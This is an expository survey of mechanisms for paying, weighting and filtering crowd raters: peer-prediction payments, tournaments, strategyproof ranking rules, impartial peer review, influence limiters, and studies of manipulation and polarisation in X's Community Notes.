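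Chen and colleagues prove that, if the other raters are truthful, a rater who reports his true ranking is at least as likely to reach any given amount of money as he would be with a false ranking. This is stronger than showing that the truth pays best on average, so it also covers raters who dislike risk or who only need a minimum score to be hired again. The proof turns a false ranking into the true one by repeatedly swapping two neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. Each swap changes only one comparison and never lowers the chance of reaching any given score.

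If everyone submitted the same made-up ranking, they would all get the highest possible score. The organiser can make this difficult by showing each rater the items in a different order and under different labels, and by rephrasing them if they are answers from a language model. Once raters have no common way of referring to the items, they earn more by telling the truth than by any other strategy except all reversing their rankings. Relabelling doesn't hide clues in the items themselves, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that raters could, for example, rank papers by the authors' institutions instead of by quality.

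The researchers tested the payment on simulated crowds of 25 raters ranking 30 items, and truthful raters were more likely than random ones to reach any given score. They also applied it to people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. These generally scored higher than random rankings, though not at every level, and the average score fell steadily as the researchers scrambled a ranking further. The tests show that the payment tracks the quality of a ranking, but not that people would work harder for it, because the people who ranked the sushi were never offered it.

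Collusion defeats the payment just as it defeats the agreement score used to detect bad raters, because the two measure the same thing.

### Prizes for the best raters

All these methods give a rater a score, which the organiser must still convert into money. Paying a fixed amount per point becomes expensive when raters can choose to work a little less carefully instead of not at all. *High-Effort Crowds* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) gives the example of a rater who scores 10 on average with full effort, which costs him $10, and 9.9 with 90% effort, which costs him $9. The last $1 of effort adds only 0.1 points, so the organiser must pay $10 per point to make it worthwhile. The rater then earns $100 on average for $10 worth of work. The organiser could deduct $90 from everyone, but raters with an unlucky score would then owe money.

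Their alternative is a tournament, in which the organiser ranks the raters by score and pays according to rank. A small improvement in score can then be worth a lot, because it may lift a rater past several others. The best design depends on the raters:

- If they care only about their average earnings, a single prize for the winner gives the most effort for the money, as long as it is large enough to make taking part worthwhile.
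- If they especially dislike working at a loss, the winner should get a bonus, a middle group should get enough to cover their effort, and the rest should get nothing.
- If they dislike risk in general, several raters should get prizes that decrease with rank.

A single prize may be too small to attract anyone. In one of the paper's examples, a prize of $80 is enough to make each of ten raters put in $10 worth of effort. But each can expect to win only $8, so none would enter. Raising that prize would induce more effort than the organiser wants, so he should spread the extra money over more raters.

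Tournaments also give raters a reason to gamble. If there is only one prize, a rater may do better with a strategy that lowers his average score but makes his score vary more, because coming last is no worse than coming second. Zhang and Schoenebeck suggest adding random noise to everyone's score, so that a little extra variation gives no advantage. This restores the incentive to be truthful but weakens the link between effort and reward, so the organiser may have to offer more money. In many of their simulations, noise with five times the spread of the original scores was enough.

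These simulations drew on two real datasets, in which people had graded chemical compounds and classified tweets. Each simulated crowd had 52 workers, who each labelled 100 items. Even with the added noise, tournaments cost much less than paying by the point, and over a wide range of effort levels they cost little more than the effort. When the scoring method had no lower limit, paying by the point cost hundreds or thousands of times as much as the effort.

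A tournament also lets the organiser set a demanding standard for prizes and a lenient one for keeping data, whereas the ranking contract uses one test for both. A careful rater who finishes in the bottom half may earn nothing, but the organiser has no reason to discard that rater's answers.

### Crowds that contain both self-interested and malicious raters

Malicious raters don't respond to these payments, and raters who care about the final ranking may give up the money to influence it. Such raters' answers also change what other raters earn. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a rater with a reliability of 0.8 expects 0.18 points when everyone else is equally reliable. If 20% of the others always give the wrong answer, he expects only 0.084. If 37.5% do, he expects nothing, and above that share he would earn more by lying.

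Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, designed payments for such a crowd. Some of its members collude and ignore money, and the others care only about money. A rater's pay depends on how much his answers reveal about other people's answers, which they measure as

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{x,y}\bigl|P(x,y)-P(x)P(y)\bigr|.$$

Here P(x, y) is the share of comparisons on which he answers x and the other rater answers y, and P(x) and P(y) are the shares of each answer separately. The sum is zero if the two sets of answers are unrelated. For pairwise comparisons with shuffled sides, it equals how far the raters' agreement rate is from one half, which is again 0.18 for two raters with a reliability of 0.8. A rater can't increase this measure by distorting his answers, because distortion can only remove information.

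The simplest version compares each rater with one other, chosen at random. It guarantees that nobody can gain more by lying than about four times the fraction of raters who are malicious. With 5% malicious raters, that limit is about 0.2, which is more than a careful rater earns in total, so the guarantee is useless.

The better version compares each rater with everyone else, using a separate batch of comparisons for each. If the honest raters are alike, their batches all show the same pattern of agreement. A malicious rater can corrupt only his own batch, so an algorithm can still estimate the common pattern, and it does so more accurately when the batches are longer. With enough raters and comparisons, the most a rater could gain by lying approaches zero.

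The proof requires that at most one rater in 900 is malicious, so in a crowd of 100 it allows none. A variant for questions with true answers first estimates those answers, then compares each rater's answers with the estimates, but it allows at most one malicious rater in 2,700. These limits come from the estimation algorithm, and a better algorithm would raise them. Until then, the result mainly shows that such payments are possible in principle.

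Schoenebeck and colleagues leave detecting and punishing malicious raters to future work, and their payment can reward a saboteur more than a careful rater. A rater who knows every correct answer and always gives the opposite one agrees with a careful rater only 20% of the time. The payment is the distance between the agreement rate and one half, so he earns 0.3 while the careful rater earns about 0.18. To avoid paying saboteurs, an organiser must still check some answers himself.

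## Raters with a stake in the result or with many accounts

Payments for honest work fail when a rater cares more about the result than about the fee. Suppose he compares all pairs of 50 items, one of them his own, and spot checks make a correct answer worth 10 cents more to him, on average, than a false one. His item appears in 49 of the 1,225 pairs, so lying about it every time costs him at most $4.90. If first place is worth $1,000 to him, lying is profitable if it raises his chance of winning by half a percentage point. If it would raise his chance by 50 points, a correct answer would have to be worth over $10 more than a false one to deter him, and an honest rater would earn more than $12,000 for the 1,225 comparisons.

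Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) proved in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* that no finite budget removes this problem entirely. In their example, a city asks n experts how likely an extreme weather event is, averages the answers, and spends $\ell$ times the average on flood barriers. It later pays the experts according to their accuracy. Some experts gain from the spending itself, perhaps through ties to a construction company.

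Suppose there are ten experts, $\ell$ is $10 million, and each expert is paid $5,000 minus a penalty proportional to the square of his error. One of them also earns $1 for every $1,000 the city spends. If he overstates the probability by 10 percentage points, his expected payment falls by $50, but the city spends $100,000 more and he gains $100. Doubling the payments only halves his most profitable exaggeration, from 10 percentage points to five. Some exaggeration is always profitable, because the gain is proportional to the overstatement and the penalty is proportional to its square.

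Wüthrich and colleagues showed that other payment schemes can't avoid this either. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the worst-case distortion of the spending is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\ell^2}{n},$$

where $\gamma$ is the sum of the experts' outside stakes and $\beta$ is the city's total budget for payments. The formula seems to favour recruiting more experts, but this helps only if the new ones have no stakes of their own. If each brings an equal stake, $\gamma$ grows as fast as n.

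A large enough budget for payments can prevent bribery, however, because a briber has to make a profit. In the model, the briber promises an expert a share of everything the city spends, including what it would have spent anyway. If the city would have spent $3 million anyway and the construction company keeps 10% of the spending as profit, bribing an expert is worthwhile when the city's budget for payments is $50,000, but not when it is $170,000.

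### Rules under which lying never helps

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others report. For rankings, "better" usually means closer to the rater's true ranking in Kendall distance.

The Kemeny ranking fails this test. Lederer and Manuel Eberl give an example with five raters, who report A B C D, C D A B, D B A C, B C D A and A D C B. The Kemeny ranking is D A B C, which disagrees with the fourth rater's on four pairs. If he reports C B D A instead, three rankings tie, and a tie-break that favours C selects C D A B. This disagrees with his true ranking on only three pairs, because he loses B over C but gains C over D and C over A.

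Lederer and Eberl proved that no strategyproof rule can both treat all raters alike and respect unanimous judgements if there are five or more items and an even number of raters, or four items and a number of raters divisible by four. Their proof starts from two small cases. For one of these, with five items and two raters, they wrote the requirements as a logical formula with about 59 million clauses, and a computer program showed in less than a minute that nothing satisfies it. They then extended the result to more items and raters, and checked the whole proof with the proof assistant Isabelle.

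Several possibilities remain:

- With three items or fewer, the Kemeny ranking is strategyproof if the organiser breaks ties suitably.
- With four items and three or five raters, some rule meets all the requirements. But no such rule can always follow the majorities when they form a consistent ranking.
- Rules that give some raters more say than others can be strategyproof without letting one person decide everything.
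- Under a weaker definition, the Kemeny ranking passes for any number of items. A liar can never gain some pairs without giving up others, as the fourth rater gave up B over C.

In the worst cases, a rater can gain a lot by lying under a rule that isn't strategyproof, which makes such a rule harder to accept than if the gains were always small. Ten items form 45 pairs, and under the Kemeny rule a rater who would get the order he wants on only one pair by being honest can sometimes get it on at least 35 by lying. Under the Borda count, lying can help even a rater who would get the order he wants on no pairs by being honest. These examples may need many raters, and the liar has to know how the others will vote.

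One rule orders items by the worst position that any rater gives them, which puts a much lower limit on what a rater can gain by lying. With ten items, lying can increase the number of pairs ordered as a rater prefers by a factor of at most eight. But one malicious rater can send any item to the bottom by ranking it last. On the seven ballots, the rule puts C first because C is the only item that nobody ranked last.

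### Strategic raters in the training of language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a language model's answers, and developers train the model by rewarding it for the kind of answer the raters prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want different things and misreport their preferences to steer the model.

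In one example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, two raters judge answers by two qualities, say, brevity and politeness. The first rater cares only about brevity, the second only about politeness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on politeness. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total value of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike politeness as much as he likes brevity, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5. They also proved that under one existing method, a single rater who exaggerates in this way can make the result almost worthless to the group.

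Strategyproof methods avoid this, but with k raters they achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit in the worst case, which is a tenth with ten raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two options fixed in advance. The fixed rater may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and both fixed options may be useless. Raters who broadly agree would lose much less.

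Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose an approximately strategyproof method. It estimates how much each rater values each quality and takes the median across raters for each quality separately. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic values consistent with the data. A rater who is on one side of the median can't move it by exaggerating further in that direction. A rater's remaining gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons he makes, so halving that gain takes four times as many comparisons.

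This guarantee assumes that the model can change each quality without affecting the others. The example with brevity and politeness violates that assumption, because the model can only make an answer briefer by making it ruder. The method also requires many more comparisons as the number of raters grows. Part of its error bound is proportional to $k/\sqrt{m}$, where k is the number of raters and m is the number of comparisons per rater, so doubling k requires quadrupling m to keep that part constant.

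### Raters who rank each other

Colleagues who rank each other for promotion, or researchers who review each other's papers, mostly care about their own position. Forbidding them to rate themselves isn't enough, because they can still mark down their closest rivals. *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* (Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues, 2022) cites a controlled experiment in which people did this. According to the survey *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), researchers have tried audits and rewards, but have worked mostly on impartial rules, under which raters' ballots can't affect their own positions.

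Impartiality, which requires that nobody's ballot affect their own position, conflicts with even modest demands on the ranking. With two people, each position determines the other, so the order can't depend on the ballots at all. *Impartial Rank Aggregation* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2023) proved that for groups of any size, no impartial rule always puts one person above another when everyone agrees on that order. With five or more people, an impartial rule can return the ranking everyone wants if they all submit the same full ranking, but the paper's rule for this uses only three people's ballots.

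Choosing the deciding raters at random gives better results. Kahng, Kotturi and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Wily People Who Rank Each Other*, designed a procedure that uses a random committee:

1. The organiser draws k committee members at random.
2. He reserves every k-th position for each member. With three members, the first may take position 1, 4, 7 and so on, and the second 2, 5, 8 and so on.
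3. Each member gets the reserved position closest to where the other members would rank him.
4. The whole committee ranks everyone else, and they fill the remaining positions in that order.

In experiments, the impartial procedures produced rankings nearly as close to the ballots as the Kemeny ranking is. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. For a group of 1,000, the formula requires a committee of about 4,600 members, more than the group contains, to keep the committee's majorities within 10 percentage points of the group's with 90% certainty.

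An impartial rule, which places each person without using that person's own ballot, cannot always stay close to the Borda count. Kahng and colleagues construct ballots that leave everyone almost tied, so that one person's own ballot determines whether he comes first or last in the Borda count. An impartial rule must ignore that ballot when placing him, so it has at least a 50% chance of putting him at least a third of the list away from his Borda position.

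The most common safeguard is to split people into two groups, each of which judges only the other's work. The organiser ranks each group separately, so nobody's judgements can affect their own result. Some submissions lose their best reviewers, who are in the same group as the author. A random split keeps at least half of the matching expertise on average, because any reviewer and author have slightly more than a 50% chance of landing in different groups.

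The loss is smaller in practice. Dhull and colleagues measured it on papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, scoring how well each reviewer's expertise matched each paper. With the real pattern of authorship, a random split lost 16.8% of the total match and their own method lost 11.7%. Removing the 53 reviewers who had written more than three papers reduced the latter loss to 8.9%, because prolific authors link many papers together, which makes those papers harder to separate.

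Ranking the groups separately also reduces accuracy, even if every judgement is perfect. Suppose an organiser splits 20 submissions at random into two halves and accepts the best two from each. The four best submissions divide evenly only 42% of the time, and on average 0.7 of them are rejected. With 1,000 submissions and 200 places, only about five of the best 200 are rejected. Splitting people into seven groups avoids loss of expertise if each submission gets three reviews, but about 12 of the best 200 are then rejected. Two groups are therefore reasonable for a conference, but outside raters are a better choice for a small committee.

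None of these safeguards stops a rater from helping a friend or harming an enemy. Two people in different groups can still agree to promote each other.

### When agreement earns influence

Weights also affect how raters behave. If a rater gains influence by agreeing with others, as with trust scores in online rating systems, he has a reason to report what he expects them to say.

Suppose A is more famous than B, and the more famous item is the better one 90% of the time. Seven raters each look at the items and judge correctly 80% of the time. One of them thinks B is better. Given A's fame, there is still a 69% chance that A is better, so another honest rater has a 62% chance of choosing A. The first rater therefore gains influence by reporting A, against his own judgement.

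If all seven follow this reasoning, they always choose the famous item. Agreement between any two raters rises from 68% to 100%, so the crowd looks more reliable. But the majority is right 90% of the time instead of 97%, and it is wrong about every overrated item. An organiser can reduce this effect by hiding other raters' answers and weighting raters by how well they do on comparisons with known answers, including some in which the less famous item is better.

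Weights based on similarity are also easy to exploit. Many shopping sites recommend what similar customers liked, and Van Roy and Yan describe how a vendor can open several accounts to praise his own products and criticise his competitors'. If these accounts also copy a customer's past ratings, the system treats them as the most similar to that customer. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* found that the common algorithms of this kind are highly susceptible to manipulation.

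Basing weights on accuracy stops raters from gaining influence merely by agreeing with others, but a patient attacker can still answer honestly until he has a high weight and then start lying.

### The influence limiter

Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed a way to make such an attacker pay for his lies in advance. A rater can do only as much damage as he has previously done good, plus a small allowance. Their summary, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describes a system that predicts what a user will like and later learns the user's own rating. The organiser chooses the number of false accounts to guard against, n, and the total damage he will accept, c. The system then works as follows:

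1. Every new rater starts with a balance of c/n.
2. When he rates an item, the system calculates how far his rating would move the prediction.
3. It moves the prediction only part of the way, so that the damage can't exceed his balance even if he is wrong.
4. When the user rates the item, the system measures how much the rater's influence reduced or increased the squared error, or whatever other measure of error it uses.
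5. It adds any improvement to his balance and subtracts any damage.

A simple way to carry out the third step is to move the prediction toward the value the rater's opinion supports, by a fraction of the distance equal to his balance, up to the full distance. Suppose the system gives an item a 50% chance of pleasing the user, a new rater's opinion would raise this to 90% at full weight, and his balance is 0.01. The prediction rises to 50.4%. If the user likes the item, the squared error falls from 0.250 to 0.246 and the balance grows to 0.014. If the user doesn't, the error rises to 0.254 and the balance shrinks to 0.006.

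The balance never falls below zero, so no account can do more than c/n of net damage, and n accounts together can do no more than c, however few honest raters there are. This limit also applies to an attacker who rates honestly at first to gain influence. With full influence, each honest rating in the example reduces the error by 0.24 and each lie can increase it by 0.56, so the attacker must give more than two honest ratings for each such lie.

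The limiter also removes the reward for copying the consensus, because a rater who repeats what the system already predicts doesn't change the prediction. Resnick and Sami showed that a rater who wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly.

The drawback is that the system ignores most of what honest newcomers say at first. In the example, a rater who is always right needs 15 ratings to reach full influence. If the organiser guards against 100 times as many accounts, the starting balance falls to 0.0001, but such a rater still needs only 29 ratings, because each success increases the balance by about 40%. In general, the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n/c.

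Resnick and Sami also proved that no other method can do fundamentally better. A system can't tell an informed newcomer from a lucky guesser until it has seen many ratings, and an attacker with more accounts has more lucky guessers. Among a million accounts that guess at random whether a user will like each item, about 30 will be right 15 times in a row. If an attacker can open unlimited accounts, a system that limits the damage must discard all the information from honest raters.

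The guarantee has other gaps. It counts every item equally, so an attacker can build up a balance on items he doesn't care about and use it to promote the one he does. It also measures only the immediate effect of a rating. An attacker who knows how the system combines ratings could submit one that distorts the predictions made after later ratings, and the limiter wouldn't reduce his balance for that. The main obstacle for an organiser who ranks items is that he must eventually learn some correct answers, because balances can't change without them.

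*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) gives a method that guarantees any group of honest users nearly the benefit they would have had if they had used only the best set of items from the start.

### Banning when a new account is cheap

Banning an account takes away the influence it has earned, but if new accounts have full influence immediately, an attacker loses only the price of opening another. Suppose he earns 10 cents per false vote and the organiser needs 50 votes to detect him. Each account brings in $5, so bans deter him only if a new account costs more than that. The organiser can ban accounts after fewer votes, but will then ban more honest raters by mistake. Making accounts more expensive also keeps out honest newcomers.

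If new accounts have little weight, a banned attacker must make another 15 or so honest ratings before he can do much harm. But under the influence limiter, banning an account that has used up its balance achieves nothing, because it had almost no influence left and its owner may return with a fresh allowance. The number of accounts to guard against, n, should therefore include every replacement the attacker could open, not just the accounts he has at one time.

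Attackers can also pay real people to vote for them. Resnick and Sami mention a market where people could buy high ratings for their articles from users of the news site Digg. Checking identities doesn't prevent this, because the accounts belong to real people. If each person can have only one account, banning sellers works better than banning false accounts, because a banned seller can't open another.

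## When disagreement is a legitimate minority view

Excluding raters can remove sincere people who want a different result. Suppose 51 raters report the ranking A C D B and 49 report B C D A. The Borda count gives C 200 points, A 153, B 147 and D 100. C wins as a compromise because everybody ranks it second, while 49 raters put A last and 51 put B last.

The organiser now checks how well each rater agrees with this result. The first group agrees with the combined ranking, C A B D, on four of the six pairs, and the second group agrees on three. If he requires agreement on at least 60% of pairs, he removes all 49 members of the second group. Every remaining ballot is A C D B, so A wins and B falls from third place to last.

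The exclusion looks like a success by his measure, because average agreement with the result rises from 59% to 100%. But if just two members of the first group had sided with the second, the same cut-off would have removed the rest of the first group instead and made B the winner.

The effect of filtering also depends on the rule. The Kemeny ranking is A C D B with or without the second group, because the first group has a majority on every disputed pair. An organiser who chose the Borda count to find a compromise gets the majority's ranking instead if he filters out the second group.

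### Evidence from outside the ballots

Methods that estimate reliability put the second group at an even greater disadvantage. If the reweighting procedure that recovered the true order from the seven ballots starts from C A B D, it gives the first group a weight of 1 and the second group a weight of 0, so the ranking becomes A C D B. The second group agrees with this ranking only on the order of C and D, so its weight drops to −2 while the first group's rises to 3. Because the second group's weight is now negative, its 49 sincere ballots count against their voters' own preferences.

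A model with one true ranking can explain a disagreement only as an error. The ballots would be the same if A C D B were the true order and the 49 were incompetent, so no calculation on the ballots alone can separate the two cases. Other evidence can help:

| Evidence | Guessing raters | Colluding raters | Sincere minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with known answers | About half right | Often right, if they behave well on tests | About as good as the majority |
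| The same question asked again | A different ranking | The same ranking | Much the same ranking |
| Reasons | Vague or irrelevant | Often alike | Specific to the items |
| Clusters of similar raters | None | One tight cluster | One or more looser clusters |

Questions with known answers are useful even when the main question is a matter of taste. People who rank flats can also say which of two flats is larger, and a minority with different tastes should answer that as well as anyone. Asking raters to rank the same items again exposes guessers, who would repeat a ranking of four items only about once in 24 attempts. Guessers also rarely form large clusters, because 49 of them would spread over the 24 possible orders, about two to each. A large group that gives the same order is therefore probably not guessing and may hold a real minority view, but its agreement can also come from collusion,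 a shared misconception or copying the same chatbot. A chatbot can also supply plausible reasons for a ranking, so the organiser should not rely on any one of these signs.

If both groups turn out to be sincere, their disagreement is information that a single ranking hides. Publishing each group's ranking and size would show that A is the first choice of half the raters and the last choice of the other half. Fleisig and colleagues found that common spam filters often removed people who merely disagreed, which suggests that organisers regularly lose such information without noticing.

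### When the minority is right

Sometimes a true ranking exists and only a minority knows it. Most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the capital is Harrisburg. Dražen Prelec and colleagues designed the "surprisingly popular" method for such questions. It asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then selects the answer that is more common than people predicted.

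In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures. Suppose 60% of people say yes, Philadelphia is the capital, and 90% would say so if it were true. Those who say yes then expect 90% to agree with them. Those who say no know that the mistake is common, and expect 60% to say yes. On average, people predict 78% yes and 22% no, so "no", with 40% of the actual answers, is more popular than expected and "yes" is less popular.

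In theory, the method finds the truth in a very large crowd if people who hold an answer think it likelier to be true than people who hold a different one do. But four items have 24 possible orders, and few people could predict how common each one is. Hosseini and colleagues therefore ask for only two rankings, the rater's own and the one he expects to be most common. They then settle each pair separately:

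1. They count the share of raters who put A above B.
2. They convert each rater's predicted ranking into a percentage, which depends on whether he expects others to agree with him.
3. They put A above B if the actual share is at least as large as the average prediction.

In their example, 40% of raters prefer A, and everyone expects B to be the more common choice. The conversion treats A's supporters as predicting 35% support for A, and B's supporters as predicting 40%. A's actual support exceeds the average prediction of 38%, so A goes first. If B's supporters were treated as predicting 45%, the average would be 41% and B would go first. In their experiment, Hosseini and colleagues chose the conversion figures by trying many values on a quarter of the questions, whose correct answers they knew, so the method needs some known answers too.

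In one experiment, 720 online workers ranked countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by auction price, four at a time. Their individual rankings were on average about as far from the truth as random ones. With the predictions added, the method came closer to the true ranking than the Borda count and five other ordinary rules in all three subjects, even though those rules had three times as many ballots. Asking for a first choice and a full predicted ranking took about as long as asking for a full ranking and a predicted first choice, but gave better results.

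The surprisingly popular method can't settle a difference in taste. If the 100 raters want different things, it only picks out the item whose support they underestimated. A rater who knows the rule can also help his favourite by predicting that few others will choose it.

### Agreement across usual opponents

An organiser who can't check the truth can look for items that opposing groups both accept. Community Notes, the social network X's fact-checking system, does this on a large scale. Users write short notes about misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if enough contributors with different points of view find it helpful. Meta's Community Notes similarly requires agreement on a note between people who disagreed about earlier ones.

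X's algorithm infers points of view from the ratings themselves. It codes them as 1, 0.5 and 0, and models the rating that rater u gives to note n as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is the rater's leniency and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness. $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a line, and their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero. This product accounts for the support that a note gets because raters are on its side of the line. A note qualifies for display if $i_n$ reaches about 0.40.

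Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gaming Consensus* that, once the raters' positions are known, scoring a note amounts to drawing a line through its ratings and taking the line's height at the neutral midpoint. Suppose 80 raters at 0.5 all rate a note 1, and 20 raters at −0.5 all rate it 0. The line's height at the midpoint is 0.5, and it would be the same if the two sides were equal in number. A note that 70% of each side finds helpful gets 0.7, although only 70 raters like it instead of 80. The real score then allows for leniency and shrinks when there are few ratings. If the 100 raters in the first example marked their top two items as helpful, C would have everyone's support and A and B would each have only one side's, so this rule would choose C.

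Community Notes also ignores raters with fewer than ten ratings, and after a first round of scoring it drops those whose ratings match the verdicts less than two thirds of the time. According to Community Notes' *Contributor Scores*, only ratings made before a note received its verdict count towards this record, so raters can't improve their record by copying published verdicts. This agreement cut-off is much like the one that removed the 49 raters, except that here a verdict needs support from both sides.

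### Less polarised, or more conformist?

X adopted this algorithm on 28 February 2022, replacing a rule that required a large enough share of positive ratings. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after. Contributors' estimated positions became less clearly divided into two camps, even among people who were active in both periods. Negative interactions rose from 32% to 39% of the total but followed the division between camps less closely. The new algorithm reached a verdict on fewer notes than the old rule would have. Ten independent evaluators rated notes from the later period as more helpful on average (28.8 compared with 15.5), but with only 160 notes the difference was not statistically significant.

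*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar narrowing after September 2022, when X began requiring new contributors to build a record of ratings that matched the final verdicts before they could write notes. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

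Bertani and colleagues interpret the narrowing as a decline in partisanship, while Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret it as conformity. The ratings can't distinguish the two, because a rater who has changed his mind leaves the same record as one who has stopped expressing his opinion. Neither study can rule out other causes either. For example, X relaxed its standard for helpful notes around the time it introduced the new requirement.

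Agreement between left and right may also be the wrong thing to require. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, largely independent of the first, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Adding an axis for it reduced prediction error on held-out ratings by 6%, while a third axis hardly helped. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

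Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) warn against adding axes in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, because a typical rater has scored less than 1% of the notes and extra axes may only fit noise. The test on held-back ratings shows that the second axis fits more than noise. It doesn't show that X should publish more of these notes, since requiring agreement on both axes would be stricter than the present rule and requiring it on either would be looser.

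### Faking agreement and suppressing notes

Requiring agreement between opponents defeats a crowd of accounts that all take the same side. But the algorithm estimates raters' viewpoints only from their past ratings, so a group can pose as opponents and then agree. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. They also found that an unfavourable rating can occasionally raise a note's score. If all the ratings so far are favourable and come from one side, a low rating from someone further out on that side makes the fitted line steeper, which can raise its value at the midpoint.

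These results apply only to the core model. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and it requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. In response to the study, X added a check that recalculates a note's score using only ratings it solicited from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, the note stays hidden. An attacker can't choose which accounts X will ask, so if X asked 1% of raters, they would need about 100 times as many accounts.

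Suppressing a note may be easier than promoting one. Truong, Wu and colleagues ran the algorithm on simulated raters in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). Even when all the raters were honest, more than 40% of helpful notes went unpublished in most conditions. In a separate test where everyone rated every note, only 1.3% of helpful notes went unpublished, which suggests that missing ratings cause much of the loss. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, the algorithm published no helpful notes. The filter had removed most such raters while they were rare, but at 12% they shifted the verdicts enough to pass it.

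Such campaigns do happen. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a published note as unhelpful. About a day later, the note was no longer public. The appeal may not have been the only cause, because notes also disappear without any campaign. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that the ratings of like-minded and opposing raters diverge after a note goes on display. It also found that leaving out the opposing raters raises the scores of notes that disappeared more than it raises the scores of other notes.

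### Telling careless raters from consistent dissenters

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by how predictable they are instead of how often they agree with the verdict. Their method first fits the Community Notes model, which estimates each rater's leniency and point of view. It then measures how far each rater's ratings are from the model's predictions, and weights the rater by one divided by the average squared gap. A rater who typically misses the prediction by 0.2 counts four times as much as one who misses by 0.4. Someone who always dissents in the same direction is predictable and so keeps his influence, while an erratic rater loses it. Using these weights to predict the following week's ratings reduced the median error by 28% and the mean error by 6%.

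Goyal and colleagues warn that rewarding consistency can reward partisans who ignore the content of notes, because their ratings can be very predictable. They instead multiply a note's helpfulness $i_n$ by a number $\rho_u$ for each rater, which measures how strongly his ratings respond to helpfulness after the model adjusts for leniency and viewpoint. A rater with $\rho_u = 0$ has no influence on the helpfulness estimate, whichever side he is on. In simulations, a randomly chosen good rater had a higher $\rho_u$ than a randomly chosen bad one more than 94% of the time.

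The first method keeps any rater with a stable view, including partisans. The second removes such partisans, but its helpfulness score comes from the raters themselves, so it could also discount a minority that has noticed something the others have missed. An organiser who already knows some of the correct answers can check which mistake is more common among the raters.

### The case for strict filtering

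If a true ranking exists and most raters are competent, most dissenters are wrong, and the combined ranking need not reflect their mistakes. In the first example, the 49 matching ballots could also come from one person with 49 accounts, and keeping them would give that person almost half the votes.

Lenient filtering can also hurt minorities. In the simulations by Truong and colleagues, a coordinated group making up about 20% of raters suppressed every helpful note on the side it targeted and left the other side's notes untouched. A filter that catches such a group early protects the people the group is trying to silence.

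Strictness can also save time. Bertani and colleagues cite research showing that notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, although half of its reposts come within about six hours. In a test on 45 million ratings, the weights proposed by Goyal and colleagues needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy on widely rated notes. No independent measure of quality was available, so accuracy here means closeness to the score a note would get with many more ratings.

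These arguments are strongest for filters that target carelessness or coordination directly. When raters are expressing preferences, the arguments give little support to excluding those whose agreement with the combined ranking falls below a cut-off.

### Raters who never take part

No filter or weight can correct for people who submit no ballot. If three members of the first group of 51 don't vote, the Kemeny ranking changes from A C D B to B C D A. The Borda count still elects C.

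Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* that 20% of Community Notes raters supply about 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters are also the most polarised. When they reran the algorithm without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 published notes lost their published status.

Small language communities have too few raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X publishes 7.8% of Greek notes and 10.9% of notes overall. After they adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%, so the algorithm doesn't seem to treat Greek notes worse once people have rated them. Of the ten language groups in the study, only Hindi remained below the overall rate. Meta's Oversight Board has warned that community notes could marginalise minority groups, and that the danger depends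 greatly on how the system works in each place.

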